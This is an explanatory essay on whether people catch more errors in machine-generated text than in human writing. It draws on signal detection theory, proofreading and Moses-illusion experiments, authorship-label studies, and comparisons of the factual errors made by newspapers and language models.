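# Do Human Reviewers Catch More Errors in Machine-Generated Text Than in Human-Written Text?

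## What it means to catch more errors

Copy-editors, translation revisers, fact-checkers and peer reviewers miss some mistakes in the text they check, and they also object to some passages that are correct. A growing share of that text is machine-generated, which raises the question of whether people check it as well as they check human writing. One hypothesis is that they check it better, because something about it is unfamiliar and makes them notice errors they would pass over in familiar human writing. The opposite seems about as plausible, since machine prose is smooth and people may read smooth prose less carefully. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because "catching more errors" can refer to several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

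For each passage in a text, a reviewer either lets it stand or flags it with a correction, a query to the author or a mark in the margin. The machine text discussed here comes mostly from language models and machine translation systems. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Its output is usually grammatical and on topic, and a false statement can look just like a true one. A machine translation system translates a text from one language into another, so a reviser can compare the result with the original. Translators use "revision" for correcting a human translation and "post-editing" for correcting a machine translation.

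### Errors found, hit rate and flags

Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of the 40 errors in one document and 8 of the 10 errors in another. The hit rate, which is the share of all errors present that the reviewer flags, is 30% for the first document and 80% for the second. The raw number of errors found depends mostly on how many errors the text contains, so a reviewer can find many errors in a bad text while missing most of them.

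The number of flags is a separate measure, because reviewers sometimes flag correct passages. The false alarm rate is the share of correct passages that a reviewer flags. A reviewer can make more flags and still catch fewer errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems, but the same distinction applies to human reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 704 comments without extended reasoning and caught 66 of the errors. With high reasoning effort, it produced 512 comments and caught 71. Across all the systems, more comments tended to go with more catches. Litvak could not say how many of the comments were wrong, because the original papers had uncatalogued flaws of their own.

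Some researchers report precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers and measured both its hit rate and its precision. The checker found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, which is its hit rate. In a separate set of 60 papers, people checked its 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Precision cannot stand in for the false alarm rate because it depends on how many errors the text contains. A reviewer with unchanged habits will have lower precision on a text with few errors than on one with many, because there are fewer errors to flag correctly.

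### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can raise even a properly counted hit rate at will. Someone who flags every sentence has a hit rate of 100% but has told the author nothing. Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory, a framework for tasks in which people must tell two kinds of thing apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard account in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Under this theory, every sentence a reviewer checks arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong sentences arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look correct and some correct sentences look odd. The reviewer flags every sentence that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong sentences and the average for correct ones. The hit rate depends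 on both the criterion and sensitivity.

The two formulas need a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half of the curve lies to the left of its midpoint, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Only 5% lies to the left of a point 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.05) is −1.645. With that,

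d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong passages from correct ones. A value of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell them apart, and larger values mean better discrimination. The criterion, c, is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag passages and negative for one who flags them readily.

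In a hypothetical example, the same reviewer reads two texts of 200 sentences, one written by a human and one by a machine. Each text has 20 wrong sentences and 180 correct ones.

| | Human text | Machine text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong sentences flagged | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct sentences flagged | 9 of 180 | 36 of 180 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.000 | 0.524 |
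| z(false alarm rate) | −1.645 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.65 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, c | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The reviewer catches four more errors in the machine text because they flag more readily there, even though they discriminate worse. If they flagged the human text as readily, with d′ still at 1.645 but the false alarm rate raised to 0.20, z(hit rate) would be −0.842 + 1.645 = 0.803. This corresponds to a hit rate of about 0.79, or 16 of the 20 errors. At equal false alarm rates, the reviewer would therefore catch a larger share of the errors in the human text than in the machine text.

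The extra flagging can still be useful. Reviewers raised 50 flags on the machine text, 36 of them needless, and 19 on the human text, 9 of them needless. For a drug leaflet, catching four more errors may well be worth 27 more needless flags. But an editor could get the same improvement on any text by telling reviewers to be more suspicious, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to unfamiliar prose.

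Cruder summaries of the same numbers give conflicting results. Reviewers do better on the machine text when measured by the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (0.50, against 0.45 for the human text), but better on the human text when measured by the percentage of correct decisions (90.5%, against 79% for the machine text). Stanislaw and Todorov list both measures among those that mix sensitivity with response bias.

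d′ has weaknesses too. It is free of bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of sentence and the two curves have the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption particularly suspect. They also describe A′, a measure that makes no such assumption, although its merits are in dispute. For the worked example A′ comes to 0.84 and 0.83, practically a tie. So the safe conclusion is that the reviewer got no better at telling wrong from right, and the stronger conclusion, that the reviewer got worse, leans on the bell curves. With only 20 errors per text the sampling error on each d′ is also around 0.3, larger than the gap between them. A real experiment would need many reviewers and preferably many texts. It would also do well to ask for graded confidence instead of a plain flag, because graded answers allow researchers to check the assumption about spread.

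When a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, the hit rate is 1 or the false-alarm rate is 0, and its z-score is infinite. The usual fix, the loglinear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct passages. A reviewer who catches 20 of 20 wrong passages then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction and the same two formulas to a language model deciding which requests to refuse.

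The right remedy also depends on which of the two quantities has changed. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually reflects a change in criterion, and that finding led to remedies that would not help inspectors whose sensitivity had dropped. More recently, researchers have debated whether short training games help people recognise false news or only make them call more news false. An early reanalysis suggested that the games only made people call more news false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* reports that a later reanalysis, covering 33 studies and more than 37,000 participants, found better discrimination and no added bias.

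Researchers have started to apply the framework to people who check AI output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. In their account, features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity and response bias. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. Both what participants read beforehand and how the information was presented changed how well they detected errors.

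### Planted errors

Researchers can compute a hit rate, the share of errors that reviewers find, only if they know how many errors a text contains. They usually insert known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a hit rate of roughly 30%, and training made little difference. The reviewers missed most of the major errors in these human-written papers, but the study doesn't show whether they would miss fewer in machine-generated text.

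Planting errors has its own problems. Litvak's first set was too easy, and the AI systems found nearly all of the errors. The harder set included deletions, such as a missing sentence on how the authors had calculated their key measure, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. A researcher who plants only errors that are visible in the text will therefore get an inflated hit rate. Litvak also concedes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, or how common each type is in real papers.

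Planted errors pose a further difficulty when comparing human and machine text. A researcher who plants an error in machine text can test whether the surrounding prose makes that mistake easier to see. But because the error is the researcher's own, the test can't establish whether people notice the mistakes that machines actually make.

The alternative is to use natural errors and have experts mark them first, but experts can miss errors too. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) collected annotations of errors in machine text and compared each annotator with nine others. A single annotator had high precision but low recall (another name for the hit rate), which means that most of what one person marks is a real error, but that person misses many others. A study that relies on one expert for its list of errors will therefore count too few errors and report too high a hit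 rate. It may also count a real error that a participant finds as a false alarm.

### The author, the label and the error

If an experiment meets all these conditions and finds a higher d′ for machine text, the result could have three explanations. Errors may stand out more in machine prose. Reviewers may read a text differently when they believe a machine wrote it, whether or not one did. Or the machine may have made a different kind of error that is easier to see in any text. Only the first explanation directly fits the hypothesis about unfamiliar writing, and each needs its own test.

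Readers' belief about who wrote a text is the easiest factor to isolate, because the text can stay the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages in a named literary style and asked which passage matched the style better. One passage in each pair came from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels and one saw swapped labels. People chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the label credited it to a human. The passages were identical in all three groups, so the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures comes from the labels.

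*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found the same pattern for ordinary prose. In its rephrasing task, the preference score for AI text rose from 51.2% without labels to 68.4% when the text was labeled "Human Generated". However, both experiments measured preference, and readers may prefer a text because it is labeled as human without missing more of its errors.

The wording of labels matters too. "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" carries the prestige of a famous author, which "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" lacks. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the judges in that repeat were AI models, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of prestige on people. A fair test of how belief affects error detection would use one text with one set of errors, assign plain and parallel labels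 at random, and give every reviewer the same instructions and time. If one group received guidelines for post-editing and the other received guidelines for revision, the guidelines could explain a difference in the errors they caught. Adding a group that sees no label would help show whether a machine label raised suspicion or a human label lowered it.

Testing the actual source is harder because it requires two texts, which can differ in many ways. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* (NMT is neural machine translation, HT human translation), took unusual care to match them. An undergraduate translated a Chinese news text and a Chinese literary text into English without machine help. The researchers ran the same originals through several translation systems and chose DeepL's output because its error count came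 closest to the student's. They then corrected one minor slip in DeepL's version of the literary text, which left 8 errors with a total severity weight of 14 on each side.

Sixteen translation students each corrected one human and one machine translation without being told which was which. The researchers recorded both missed errors and needless changes to correct sentences, so a student could not look good just by changing a lot.

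This is close to a fair test, but the texts are only four sentences long, and the errors match in number and weight but not necessarily in type. The students also had to say who they thought had translated each text, but those guesses are hard to use as a measure of belief because the errors can influence them. One student based a guess about a human translation on the fact that it "even includes a spelling error". If students who guess "machine" turn out to have found more errors, those errors may have led them to that guess.

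Random assignment avoids that problem. Li and Daems describe an earlier experiment by Daems and Macken in which some professional translators were given a machine translation but believed they were revising human work. Others were given a human translation but believed they were post-editing machine output. Varying both the actual source of the text and what people believe about it allows researchers to estimate the two effects separately.

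*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detecting machine text in Russian, raises the possibility that part of an apparent difference between groups of writers comes from the conditions under which each group usually writes. The same could be true of differences in how many errors reviewers catch. A hurried student and a carefully instructed model differ in their working conditions as well as in being human or machine, so a fair comparison gives both the same brief, topic and length.

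The last factor is the kind of error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) argues that research since the arrival of large language models has concentrated on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, and has neglected the factual errors people make. It therefore draws its examples from published corrections. If one kind of error is easier to spot, hit rates will differ even for a reviewer who ignores style and author. Researchers could test this by putting typical machine errors into one copy of a text and typical human errors into another, with the same label on both copies and the errors matched in number, seriousness and position.

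Researchers studying the effect of a text's actual source must decide whether to match the errors in machine and human samples. Matching them isolates the effect of the prose, but it removes a difference that exists in practice. An editor who wants to know whether future machine drafts will be checked well should leave the natural errors in, while a psychologist who wants to know whether familiarity hides errors has to match them. A study can answer one of these questions and reveal little about the other.

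### Guessing the author

Many studies test whether people can tell AI writing from human writing, but they don't measure how well people find errors. A hit in these studies means correctly identifying a machine text as machine-written, whether or not it contains errors.

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 participants tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some came from Twitter users and some from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, and participants judged whether each tweet was true and who had written it. They recognised 92% of the false human tweets and 89% of the false machine tweets. They also wrongly called 28% of the true human tweets false, against 16% of the true machine tweets. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 2.0 for human tweets and 2.2 for machine tweets. This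 reverses the worked example, since participants caught slightly more falsehoods in the human tweets but were slightly better at telling true from false in the machine tweets. The study did not match the tweets for kind or difficulty of falsehood, so the difference cannot be attributed to authorship.

The same people could judge the content of the tweets well, but they could not tell whether a person or a machine had written them. They labeled 37% of the machine tweets and 37% of the human tweets as machine-written, which gives a d′ of 0.

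Errors are also a poor way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players marked sentences they took to be machine-generated and gave a reason. Those who cited bad grammar scored worst. People make grammatical mistakes too, and language models made few by then.

Most people are bad at guessing whether a person or a machine produced something. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which people who use language models daily for their writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. In experiments on error detection, hiding the label does not hide the source from such readers.

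Asking people to guess who wrote a text can also change how they read it. In one small experiment that Ramos includes, participants who knew beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. An experimenter who wants both measurements should therefore collect the corrections first and ask about the author afterwards.

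## How familiarity makes readers miss errors

The hypothesis about unfamiliar prose rests on an older, more general belief that people overlook mistakes in writing they know well. Psychologists have been testing this belief since at least the early 1980s, and a fair amount of their evidence goes against it.

A reader can be familiar with a piece of writing in four ways. They may know the text itself, because they wrote it or have read it before. They may know its wording and style, as fluent readers of English know common words and sentence patterns. They may know the kind of error, such as a doubled "the", because they have seen or made it many times. Or they may know the author, and so have some idea of how careful that person is. A stranger's letter in plain English is a new text by a new author, but its wording is familiar and its errors probably are too. Results from people rereading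 a text they know may therefore not apply to someone checking that letter.

### Proofreading a text one already knows

In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) had readers get to know a passage and then look for spelling errors in it within a limited time. Contrary to what most writers would expect, readers found more errors in these familiar passages than in ones they were seeing for the first time.

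The time limit makes that result ambiguous, because people may have read familiar passages faster and so reached more of the errors before time ran out. In a follow-up, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible confound from the earlier design and found that people detected errors both faster and more accurately in familiar passages, so speed alone doesn't explain the gain.

Levy and Begin found that proofreaders who knew a passage still processed both the print and the meaning, only more efficiently, rather than just scanning for odd-looking strings of letters. Their preferred explanation is that a known passage takes less effort to understand, which leaves more attention for the spelling.

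*Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986) reports five further experiments on familiarity with the text. Readers got faster each time they met a passage but no worse at spotting nonwords such as "studemt". They still read faster when the typescript changed, so the gain didn't depend on remembering what the page looked like. Familiarity also helped readers detect real words that broke the grammar or sense of a sentence, and they kept detecting these well over repeated readings.

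In all these experiments, readers might have remembered where the errors were. Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead, in *Fluent Rereading*, ruled that out by changing the misspellings on every reading. People read the same text four or five times, crossing out misspellings as they went. They got faster, and their error detection stayed level or improved. Levy, Nicholls and Kohen found much the same in children. Both good and poor readers got faster and detected errors better on later readings. These results count against Kenneth Goodman's influential 1967 idea that skilled readers sample the print and guess the rest, because readers who were mostly guessing should have missed more errors as they came to know the text.

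Those readers knew somebody else's text. The result changes when people proofread their own writing, because they know the text, the style and the author. In one experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and began proofreading 20 minutes later. The experiment compared how well they proofread their own essay, another student's essay that they had first read in an error-free version, and another student's essay that was new to them. A typical error was "student like" for "student life". Students did best on the other student's essay they had already read, worse on the unfamiliar one and worst on their own. A second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, suggested that students did worse on their own essays because they knew them extremely well, and that having written them did no additional harm.

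Later experiments compared ways of becoming familiar with a text. People read an error-free passage, then either typed it out word for word or wrote an essay based on it. Both made them faster at proofreading afterwards, but only typing made them more accurate. With single sentences, typing the sentence or judging whether it described a drawing also improved accuracy, while composing one did not. Composing left people with the strongest feeling of familiarity, which may have led them to see the words they expected.

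An experiment on collaborative writing casts doubt even on the finding about one's own writing. A computer program put errors into the function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "to") of two passages, one by the proofreader and one by someone else. Each error turned one real word into another, so spell-checkers would struggle to find it. This time knowing the text helped, apparently because the errors stood out against writing that the proofreaders recognised as theirs. Changing the typescript substantially seemed to weaken the advantage, which conflicts with the common advice to switch fonts before proofreading your own work. It's unclear why this result differs from the one with the student essays. One possible reason is that a program chose the errors, whereas someone checking a real draft faces mistakes that come from their own habits.

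Wording can affect proofreading even when the reader has never seen the text. In another proofreading task, people first read, copied, memorised or paraphrased a set of sentences, half of which contained errors. They proofread more slowly and less accurately when the error was in a common word, and also when the rest of the sentence made the word easy to predict. The effect of memorising depended on the sentence, and memorising a highly predictable one could make people more likely to overlook its error. Results were also mixed when people searched for a single target letter. They missed the letter in content words more often in nursery rhymes and other well-known verses than in matched unfamiliar sentences, but if anything they did slightly better on function words.

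Most of this can plausibly be reconciled if prior knowledge both frees attention and gives readers an expectation of what comes next. The expectation is useful as long as readers still compare it with the print, which makes a misspelling easy to notice. But when the expectation is so strong that readers accept a rough match, they can miss errors. This is most likely with sentences they have just written and with errors in short, common words.

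### Doubled, missing and swapped words

In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) review experiments, many from Staub's laboratory, on those same short, common words. The readers have not seen the sentences before and know nothing about the author, so any familiarity lies in the wording and the kind of error.

In one experiment, 51 students read 108 sentences one at a time while a device tracked their eye movements. A comprehension question followed most sentences. After 36 of the sentences, the students were asked whether anything was wrong. Each of those 36 appeared in one of four versions. The d′ values below are rough estimates calculated from the average rates.

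| Version | Example | Share of trials reported as wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | jumped off the swing | 3% | |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | 90% | 3.2 |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67% | 2.3 |
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 1.8 |

The same students read all four versions in random order, so they could not have become more suspicious of one version than another before reading it. They noticed a second "the" 46% of the time and a second noun 90% of the time. In very similar experiments on swapped neighbouring words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus", readers noticed about 86% of the errors. The large difference in detection between "the" and nouns is a strong reason to match the kinds of error closely in any comparison of two authors.

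Readers miss a doubled "the" partly because their eyes skip short words, but skipping isn't the main cause. Eyes move along a line in jumps, resting on most words and passing over many of the short ones, and the students looked at both copies of a doubled "the" in only 20% of trials. When they did look at both, they still missed the error 34% of the time. By comparison, they missed a doubled noun about 10% of the time when they looked at only one copy. If they had looked at both copies of "the" in every trial and still missed 34% of the errors, their overall miss rate for the doubled "the" would have fallen only from 54% to 34%.

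Inattention doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. Slower readers detected somewhat more doubled "the"s and swapped words, but the correlations were weak (0.26 for doubled "the"s, which was only marginally significant, and 0.34 for swapped words). Readers who missed an error hadn't sped up on that sentence, and they lingered and looked back no more than they did on a correct sentence. Huang and Staub also describe a study of 17 children aged seven and eight, who read very slowly and rarely skipped the critical words. The children reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a doubled "the" and in 17% of the correct sentences, so they weren't detecting the repetition, although they caught 70% of the doubled nouns.

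Some researchers think that readers recognise several words at once and sometimes lose track of the order. Huang and Staub doubt it. The idea might account for swapped words, but it is hard to see how it would hide a missing "the", or why it would hide a doubled "the" so much better than a doubled noun. They favour the noisy-channel theory of Gibson and colleagues. On this theory, readers treat the words on the page as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant, and they work out the likely message quickly and without being aware of it. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

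P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The first term on the right is how likely the writer was to mean a particular message, and the second is how likely that message was to end up as the words on the page.

In the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter," the writer either dropped a "to" or meant that a candle received a daughter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the writer means the sensible thing 99% of the time and drops a "to" 2% of the time. The sensible message then has a weight of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 and the strange one 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so the probability of a missing "to" is 0.0198 / 0.0296, or about 67%. A reader who reaches the sensible meaning fast enough may never notice the omission.

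"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" makes sense only if the writer added the "to" by mistake, which people seldom do. If it happens 0.1% of the time, the probability that the writer meant the sensible message drops to 9%, so the reader will probably take the strange sentence literally. In experiments, Gibson and colleagues found that people readily supplied a missing "to" but rarely ignored an extra one.

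Familiarity with a kind of error could hide it, because readers mentally correct slips they know are common and stumble over rare ones. For the doubled "the", Staub's laboratory suggests that readers attribute the repetition to their own eyes. Readers often recognize a "the" in peripheral vision and then look directly at it anyway, so a second "the" feels like the same word seen twice. This seldom happens with a noun.

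The theory has some unresolved problems. Gibson and colleagues tested it partly with questions such as whether the daughter had received something, and a person who answers yes may have noticed the mistake and charitably ignored it. The theory also holds that readers perceive the error before correcting it, yet their eye movements show no sign that they do. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes take in two words before fitting either into the sentence, so they correct the error before it causes any difficulty. They add that brain recordings might show a response to the error that eye movements don't.

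### The Moses illusion

Readers also accept false statements that they know enough to reject. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) review the research that followed in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Erickson and Mattson had warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions. When Erickson and Mattson rewrote the questions as true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, the error rate fell to 26.5%.

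Readers miss the wrong name because it nearly fits. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead. Similar-sounding names strengthen it, and many people accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. According to the partial-matching account, readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly, and look closer only if that comparison fails. The familiar thing in this case is the story the words call to mind, so the illusion belongs with familiarity of wording more than with the other three kinds. People fall for the question without having seen it before or knowing who wrote it. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite evidence that expertise in the subject reduces the illusion.

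Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question the asker must have meant. They put a "can't say" option on the screen for every question. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them distorted like the Moses question. The students gave the tempting wrong answer to 49% of the distorted questions, so having no chance to object doesn't explain the illusion. Some of these answers probably came from ignorance, because people in a separate test knew the key fact only about 70% of the time. In two of the four experiments, which had 914 participants in all, people could win or lose money on their answers. This reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness doesn't explain much of it either.

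In the same data, the 98 students chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.0 and a criterion of roughly 0.8. They could tell the two apart to some extent but were reluctant to object. Kamas, Reder and Ayers also attribute the illusion mainly to reluctance in a 1996 paper, which Carnegie Mellon University lists with the subtitle "Response bias not sensitivity". If they are right, anything that reduces the illusion may do so by making people more willing to object to everything.

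### Hard-to-read type

The best-known attempt to weaken the illusion made the question harder to read. Text that is easy to take in tends to feel familiar, even when that ease, called processing fluency, comes only from clear print. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) reasoned that awkward print should make a question feel less familiar and lead people to examine it. They gave 32 undergraduates the Moses question in either black Arial or a grey script font. Of those who read it in Arial, 15 of 17 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) who read it in the script font. In a second experiment, they asked 60 undergraduates what swallowed Joshua, although the man in the story is Jonah. The share who missed the error was 47% with the easy-to-read print and 23% with the harder print.

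Each participant also answered an error-free question, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, the script font cut correct answers to this question from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15, the same counts as for wrong answers to the Moses question. If abandoning one's first answer counts as flagging an error, the flag rate rose from 12% to 47% on both questions, and readers of the script font were no better than other readers at telling the flawed question from the sound one.

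Awkward print looks more helpful if only "can't say" counts as a flag. With it, these responses to the Moses question rose from 1 of 17 to 6 of 15, and nobody gave one to the question about Switzerland. In the second experiment, the loss on the Switzerland question was smaller and not statistically significant. Each person saw only one distorted question, and each font was tested on only 15 to 30 people, so the results don't show whether awkward print made people more discerning or just less confident.

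The broader claim that awkward print makes people think harder has weaker support. In its most famous demonstration, people supposedly solved more maths problems with a tempting wrong answer when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on solution rates, although the fonts did slow people down slightly. Korn, Ries and colleagues tested whether hard-to-read fonts reduce framing effects, where people's choices depend on how the options are worded. They found no reliable benefit in samples of 158 and 271, but did find one in a preregistered study of 732. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* (2018) lists positive results from several areas alongside five papers that failed to find or replicate such effects. The Moses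 result may well be real, but it is weak evidence that people generally check difficult prose more carefully.

### What to expect from an unfamiliar writer

None of these experiments varied how well readers knew the author while holding everything else constant. Having people proofread their own essays comes closest, but they also know the text extremely well, so the effect of knowing the author can't be separated from the effect of knowing the text.

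The noisy-channel theory's prediction depends on what the reader assumes about the stranger. In the example of the mother and the candle, the probability of a missing "to" was 67% when the reader assumed that the writer means strange things 1% of the time. If the reader assumes 10%, the probability falls to 16%, and the reader is more likely to notice the oddity. If the reader instead thinks that the writer drops a "to" 10% of the time, the probability rises to 92%, and the reader corrects more omissions without noticing them. There is some evidence for the first case. When Gibson and colleagues mixed more implausible sentences into an experiment, people became less likely to "correct" the implausible ones. Unfamiliarity could therefore make errors easier to notice if it leads readers to expect strange meanings, or harder to notice if it leads them to expect typing mistakes.

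For a stranger who writes ordinary, fluent English, I would expect little change in most of the errors described above.

The wording of machine-generated text is as familiar to readers as a friend's, so they should miss doubled "the"s and nearly right names about as often in both. They may catch slightly fewer spelling errors in machine-generated text than in a passage they already know, because they have to spend attention on following the new text. The clearest case for readers catching more errors in machine-generated text is when it is compared with a draft they have just written themselves, but experiments disagree even on that comparison.

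Writing by a stranger with an odd or laborious style is harder to predict. The effort of reading it might make people more alert, but in Song and Schwarz's first experiment, effortful reading also made them doubt a correct answer. Readers who work hard to follow the sentences may also have less attention left for errors.

These experiments also tested a narrow range of errors. Nearly all were wrong letters, wrong small words or wrong names in single sentences or short texts, and the reader already knew the correct version. Readers can't catch a faulty inference or an unsupported figure in a long report by comparing it with a spelling or story they know, so experiments on typos don't show whether such errors are easier to find in a stranger's prose.

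## Which errors stand out in human and machine text

An error stands out when it differs greatly from what the reader expects at that point. The size of this difference is the error's salience, and it depends on the reader as well as the error. A historian may notice a misdated battle that most people would miss. Unfamiliarity can make machine errors easier to catch only if they tend to differ more from readers' expectations than human errors do.

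### Measuring surprise

Information theory has a measure of how unexpected a word is, known as surprisal. If a word has probability p of coming next, its surprisal in bits is

s = −log₂ p

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit to its surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the power of 10.

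Readers tend to slow down at improbable words. After "The surgeon washed her", a reader might give "hands" a probability of 1/2 and "piano" a probability of 1/1024, and would probably reread "piano" to check that they hadn't misread it. A plausible wrong date doesn't prompt a second look. A reader who knows only that a treaty dates from some year in a 32-year period might give each year a probability of 1/32, so the right year and a wrong one would both have a surprisal of 5 bits.

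Detection therefore depends on how much more surprising the wrong word is than the right one would have been:

s(wrong) − s(right) = log₂ [p(right) / p(wrong)]

The difference is 9 bits for the piano and 0 for the treaty, but it can also be negative. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* includes the example of the Tokyo Olympics, which kept the name "Tokyo 2020" but took place in 2021. If a reader who vaguely remembers the name gives 2020 a probability of 1/2 and 2021 a probability of 1/8, the difference is −2 bits, and the reader is more likely to question the correct year than the wrong one. For the same reason, a text full of odd but correct wording will produce extra false alarms along with any extra hits.

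Surprisal is only a rough guide to what people notice. A second "the" right after the first is extremely improbable, yet the students in Huang and Staub's review missed it 54% of the time. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) tried to predict how natural people would find a translated sentence from the probability of each word given the four before it. A score based on the least likely word had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.04). The best score, which left out the most and least likely words and averaged the middle half, had a correlation of only 0.36. Some errors, such as a missing caveat or a conclusion that doesn't follow, contain no improbable words.

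### Typical human and machine errors

To find out what mistakes people make, *An Empirical Analysis* sorted the errors behind 234 corrections to articles in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, published between 2020 and 2023.

| Kind of error | Example (wrong, then right) | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Washington State, Oregon State | 57 |
| Whole phrase | imposed sanctions on Deloitte, criticized KPMG | 30 |
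| Figure with the same number of digits | 30 million yen, 35 million yen | 29 |
| Date | June 2020, June 2021 | 24 |
| Characters that sound the same | two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 |
| Related term | sales, operating profit | 18 |
| Number of digits | 2 tons, 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Opposite | youth employment, youth unemployment | 14 |
| Unit or period | per barrel, per gallon | 11 |
| Other words and grammar | proposed a budget, expected to propose one | 13 |

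The same-sound errors come from how people type Japanese. The typist enters a word by its sound, the software offers matching characters, and it's easy to accept the wrong ones.

The researchers looked for the same kinds of error in 620 false answers from language models. Only one answer had a same-sound error, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit, whereas these three kinds made up 49 of the 234 errors (21%) in the newspaper. When a model got a name wrong, it often gave another name of the same type, such as a different former prime minister in place of Shinzo Abe. The models' wrong numbers mostly had the right number of digits.

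The errors in the sample count against the idea that machine errors are more conspicuous than human ones. A wrong unit often gives an absurd result. If an article put the record for the heaviest person at 635 g instead of 635 kg, most readers would notice without knowing the true figure. People make errors like this, but the models in the sample hardly ever did, and their errors left believable names or numbers in the text.

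The two samples aren't closely comparable, though. The newspaper errors got past a writer and an editor, and somebody noticed them later, so the sample leaves out both the errors that editors caught and those that nobody has found. The errors that remain seem to be hard to spot. When asked to mark the wrong words in articles, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate) of 52% on words the researchers had swapped artificially and 16.9% on real corrections. The machine errors came from unedited answers to questions. The researchers chose 375 of the 620 because the correct answer was a number, and other people had deliberately induced those 375 errors to build a test set. The comparison is better evidence of which kinds of error each side makes than of how often it makes them.

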